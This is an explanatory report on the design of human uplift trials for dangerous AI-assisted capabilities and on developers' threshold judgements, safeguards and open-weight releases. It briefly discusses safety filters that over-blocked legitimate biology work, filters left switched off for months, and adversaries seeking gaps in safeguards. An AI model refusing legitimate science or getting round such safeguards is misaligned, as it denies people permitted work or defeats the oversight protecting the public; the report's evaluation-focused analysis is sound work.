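The people who run uplift trials already worry about what a few days or weeks can show. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. They started with researchers whose trials they had found in the literature, asked each one to suggest others, and contacted 53 people in all. Two members of the team separately checked each transcript for recurring problems.

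The interviewees had worked on 16 trials, six of them on biology. The median trial had 110 participants. Paskov and colleagues tried several times to recruit people from AI companies but interviewed only one, so the interviews are a better guide to independent research than to the trials that developers run before a release.

### Problems that grow with time

The interviewee from the AI company thought that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift in a trial, but might succeed if given "six months to learn about GenAI". This is an experienced researcher's guess, and in the eight-week laboratory trial, people with more AI experience didn't benefit more from using AI. Researchers can test participants' skill with AI beforehand, balance that skill across the arms, or start with a lesson. These steps make the comparison fairer, but they don't give beginners six months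 of practice.

The model can also change during a trial. One interviewee had planned a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install tools, and then the same models began refusing more requests. Of the nine problems in the interviews, this is the only one that Paskov and colleagues consider specific to AI models, since a drug doesn't change halfway through a medical trial. If some participants get a new version before others, the comparison is no longer valid. If everyone gets it at once, the comparison is still valid, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. That is arguably the right thing to measure for a persistent adversary, whose model also changes, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs a trial of a fixed version.

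Keeping AI away from the control arm also gets harder as trials get longer. One interviewee expects far more cheating than in drug trials, where control patients usually can't get the drug. If 1% of the control arm secretly started using a chatbot each week, about 8% would have done so after eight weeks and about 23% after six months. In the report's earlier time model, AI adds 26 percentage points after 1,000 hours. If those 23% got the full benefit, a trial would measure only about 20 points.

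The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms, and an amnesty at the end in which people could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Bonuses for good results give the control arm more reason to cheat.

Even a well-run trial can mislead people who apply its result too broadly. One interviewee said people often confuse two questions. A trial measures how well people use AI for a task now, but those deciding on a release want to know how well people would do a few years later, after becoming much better at using it. No trial that ends before the release can measure this directly. Another interviewee complained that developers' model cards often leave out whether participants had a day or a week.

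### The price of longer trials

Short, tightly controlled sessions keep the trial arms separate and the model fixed, but they don't much resemble real use. Longer, more natural trials give participants time to swap tips and use forbidden tools, and the model they started with may be replaced before the trial ends. Paskov and colleagues don't expect one design to solve this, and recommend basing policy on several studies with different weaknesses.

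Longer trials have a statistical advantage because more people succeed. In the time model, a 156-hour trial needs about 135 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting AI's effect, while a 1,000-hour trial needs about 55. But the longer trial takes 110,000 hours of participants' time, compared with 42,000. If one in twenty people left each month, the longer trial would also lose about a quarter of its participants within six months, and the control arm would probably lose more of the people who rely on AI.

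The eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR, or about $80 per scheduled participant-hour. At that rate, 110,000 hours would cost nearly $9 million. That estimate is probably too high, because Righetti says most of the costs were fixed and adding another AI model would have been straightforward.

Righetti thinks the shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial took four people's full attention for over a year. By comparison, he estimates that the virology test with images cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Researchers can rerun those tests on each new model, but models now tend to outscore the experts within months.

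Four new frontier models came out while the eight-week trial was running. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial of that length. Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick automated tests that developers run in between. Trials in which each person worked for six months could keep to that schedule only if several overlapped.

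### Training people in dangerous skills

A months-long trial with truly hazardous tasks would teach some participants to carry them out. With 55 people per arm and the success rates from the time model, about 42 in the AI arm and 27 in the control arm would finish with that ability. It is hard to imagine that an ethics board would or should approve this.

Harmless stand-in tasks remove most of the danger, but some skills would carry over to harmful work. Universities teach many of the basic techniques to students every year, so teaching them to a few dozen more people adds little risk. Practice at combining the techniques into one long project without a teacher is rarer, and that ability is what a trial of long learning would most need to measure. Researchers could stop the trial before participants combine all the techniques, and they could screen applicants, though screening out suspicious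 people would make the volunteers even less like adversaries.

The records also need protection, because six months of conversations in which a model without safeguards helps people fix their mistakes could serve as a manual. One interviewee recommended advisory boards that include national security specialists, and Paskov and colleagues suggest giving outsiders different levels of detail depending on who they are. Participants' interests matter too. Members of the control arm might have to give up AI for half a year of study or work, and paying them enough to prevent dropout could pressure them to stay when they would rather quit.

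### Designs that would measure learning

The smallest change to the eight-week design would be to allow studying at home, which Hong and colleagues forbade. Researchers could randomly allow half of each arm to do so and see whether AI helps more when people can also use it as a tutor in the evenings. This would split the trial into four smaller groups, making the results less precise. It would also be much harder to keep the control arm from using AI, since a restricted laptop doesn't stop participants from using their own phones.

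Testing people both with and without AI would separate what they have learned from the answers AI gives them during the test. The table gives invented success rates for people who have practised for six months.

| How people practised | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | 50% |
| With AI | 35% | 70% |

People who had AI throughout score 40 points higher than people who never had it. Twenty of those points are uplift from the model's answers, since people who practised without AI gain that much when they get a model on the day of the test. Five come from learning that shows even without the model. The other 15 appear only when people have practised with AI and also have the model during the test, perhaps because they have learned how to ask it questions and when to doubt it. A classroom exam would measure the five points, and a one-day trial would probably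 measure something close to the 20.

This design requires several tasks of equal difficulty, because people remember a task they have already done. Participants also learn from the tests themselves, and a control arm that has used a chatbot for one test is no longer a clean control. Researchers could save the test with AI for the last day, but then they wouldn't see how the value of AI changed from month to month.

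Recording when each person succeeds gives more information than counting successes at a deadline. In the time model, a trial that recorded these times until everyone finished would need 33 people per arm to detect a doubling of speed, compared with 55 if it only counted successes at 1,000 hours. But one in twenty people without AI would need more than 5,000 hours, so a real trial would stop earlier and need between 33 and 55 people per arm.

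Timing several milestones could also show whether AI's help grows. If people with AI reached the first milestone 1.2 times as fast as people without it and finished the last stage twice as fast, they might have been getting better at using AI, or AI might suit the later work better. Researchers would have to grade samples every few days, and they would learn little about people who would never finish.

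Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. If ten people joined each of two arms every month and stayed for six months, the laboratory would have to hold 120 people at a time. The first full results would take six months, and new ones would then arrive monthly.

Such a trial could separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models, which none of the studies of experienced users did. When a new model came out, people in their sixth month and people in their first would get it on the same day. If the sixth-month group included people who had practised without AI, the researchers could also separate the effect of experience with AI from that of experience with the work. The trial would need a permanent laboratory and staff, and its results would always describe a slightly outdated model.

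Long trials could be much cheaper if they taught harmless stand-in skills. Learning to keep delicate plant tissue alive or to repair old electronics takes months and manual work, and anyone can check the results. Researchers could use existing courses. An interviewee from a university noted that companies often introduce products in stages, which creates a comparison group for free. A technical college could do the same by giving AI to half its classes a term before the rest, as Li and colleagues did with university classes.

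Nobody knows how well progress in a harmless skill predicts progress in a dangerous one, and the comparison would end once the other classes got access. Even so, a course like this, with tests both with and without AI, would probably provide the most information about long learning for the money. It would supply the missing estimate of how AI's help changes over months, and laboratory trials could then check whether the same pattern holds for biology.

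### Deciding without the evidence

Developers can't wait for such trials, so they have to allow for what they don't know. A model crosses CB-1, one of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does. The resulting protections include filters that block dangerous requests in real time, checks on anyone who wants an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

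Anthropic (2026) took the same approach to Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the small, fast Claude Haiku 5.5, which it released in September and October. It assessed Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without experts or participants.

Anthropic already assumes that its models give novices significant help with known weapons, so it matters less for these decisions whether a two-day trial understates that help. The size of the error still affects how strong the safeguards need to be. Anthropic says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of staff, but it also produces fewer measurements of how far past the threshold the models are.

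Righetti argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, since recent filters probably took teams of engineers months to develop. But safeguards can also be too strict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original filters had blocked a lot of legitimate science.

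Safeguards also work only where they are turned on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, until April 2026. This gap affected contractors and not the general public, but a patient adversary has more time than a trial participant to look for such gaps.

Over months of learning, a novice can also become a more sophisticated user. WDBO, an American radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at content that might help novices. The company had judged those models too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. A novice who studied for a year could ask a specialist's questions, which filters designed for novices might not catch.

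### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's second threshold, CB-2, is about new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

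In September Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, largely because of what experts found when they tried to get dangerous help from it. They rated the help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0.

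Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but criticised how much the decision depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. The disagreement among the chemists supports that criticism. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. They suspected that one automated test had given the model fewer resources than its human competitors, which would make it look weaker than it is.

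The experts' ratings reflect what they could do with a model they had only just received. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. A team could learn to challenge the model over several months. Practice would be less likely to make up for the model's shortage of new ideas, since it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it. The CB-2 judgement rests on both weaknesses, so it depends partly on one that users could learn to work around.

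Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the threshold's new wording covers only models that replace scarce experts and ignores other ways to develop a new weapon. One of those ways might be for a team of ordinary scientists to gradually become much better with AI's help, and short tests are least able to measure this route. Mowshowitz also notes that the trust with the power to request an external review of Anthropic's risk report had not requested one.

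### OpenAI and Google

In August 2026, OpenAI was also slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI has since released the model. Anthropic said it had become less confident in its assessment of an unreleased internal model because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. Those tests can no longer help set a safety margin.

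In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among other developers, though it must have left out OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, and both companies may have run trials since. Paskov and colleagues cite frameworks from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI that set thresholds based on evaluations. But a developer without human trials has to infer what people could do with its model from tests of the model alone, and would need an even wider margin to allow for months of learning.

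### Models with downloadable weights

Righetti's proposal for two trials a year assumes that developers can correct their mistakes. If a trial finds more uplift than expected a few months after a release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the filters or give different people different access. In November, for example, Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the public with strong biology safeguards and to approved organisations as Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Righetti says the proposal doesn't work for releases that a company can't reverse.

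Open-weight models also remove some of the obstacles to learning over months. Nobody can close the user's account, and no company reads the conversations. The model never changes without warning, so instructions that worked in the first month still work in the twelfth. An adversary is therefore more likely to get the full benefit of long practice, and a trial that misses this benefit is more misleading.

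An adversary may already have an open model almost as good as the one being released, so the release may add little. But one interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison shifts a little with each release and nobody notices the total change. If five releases in a row each multiplied an adversary's chance of success by 1.2, together they would multiply it by about 2.5. An eight-week trial of the usual size couldn't reliably detect any single step, so trials of open models also need a fixed comparison, such as people with no AI.

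Developers of open-weight models therefore have more reason than others to leave a wide margin or wait for longer trials. They could first offer a new model only through their own servers, with filters, while trial participants used an unfiltered copy for several months. Publishing the weights later would reduce the developer's lead and delay researchers who need their own copy. But the developer would see how much better people get with the model before losing the ability to withdraw it.
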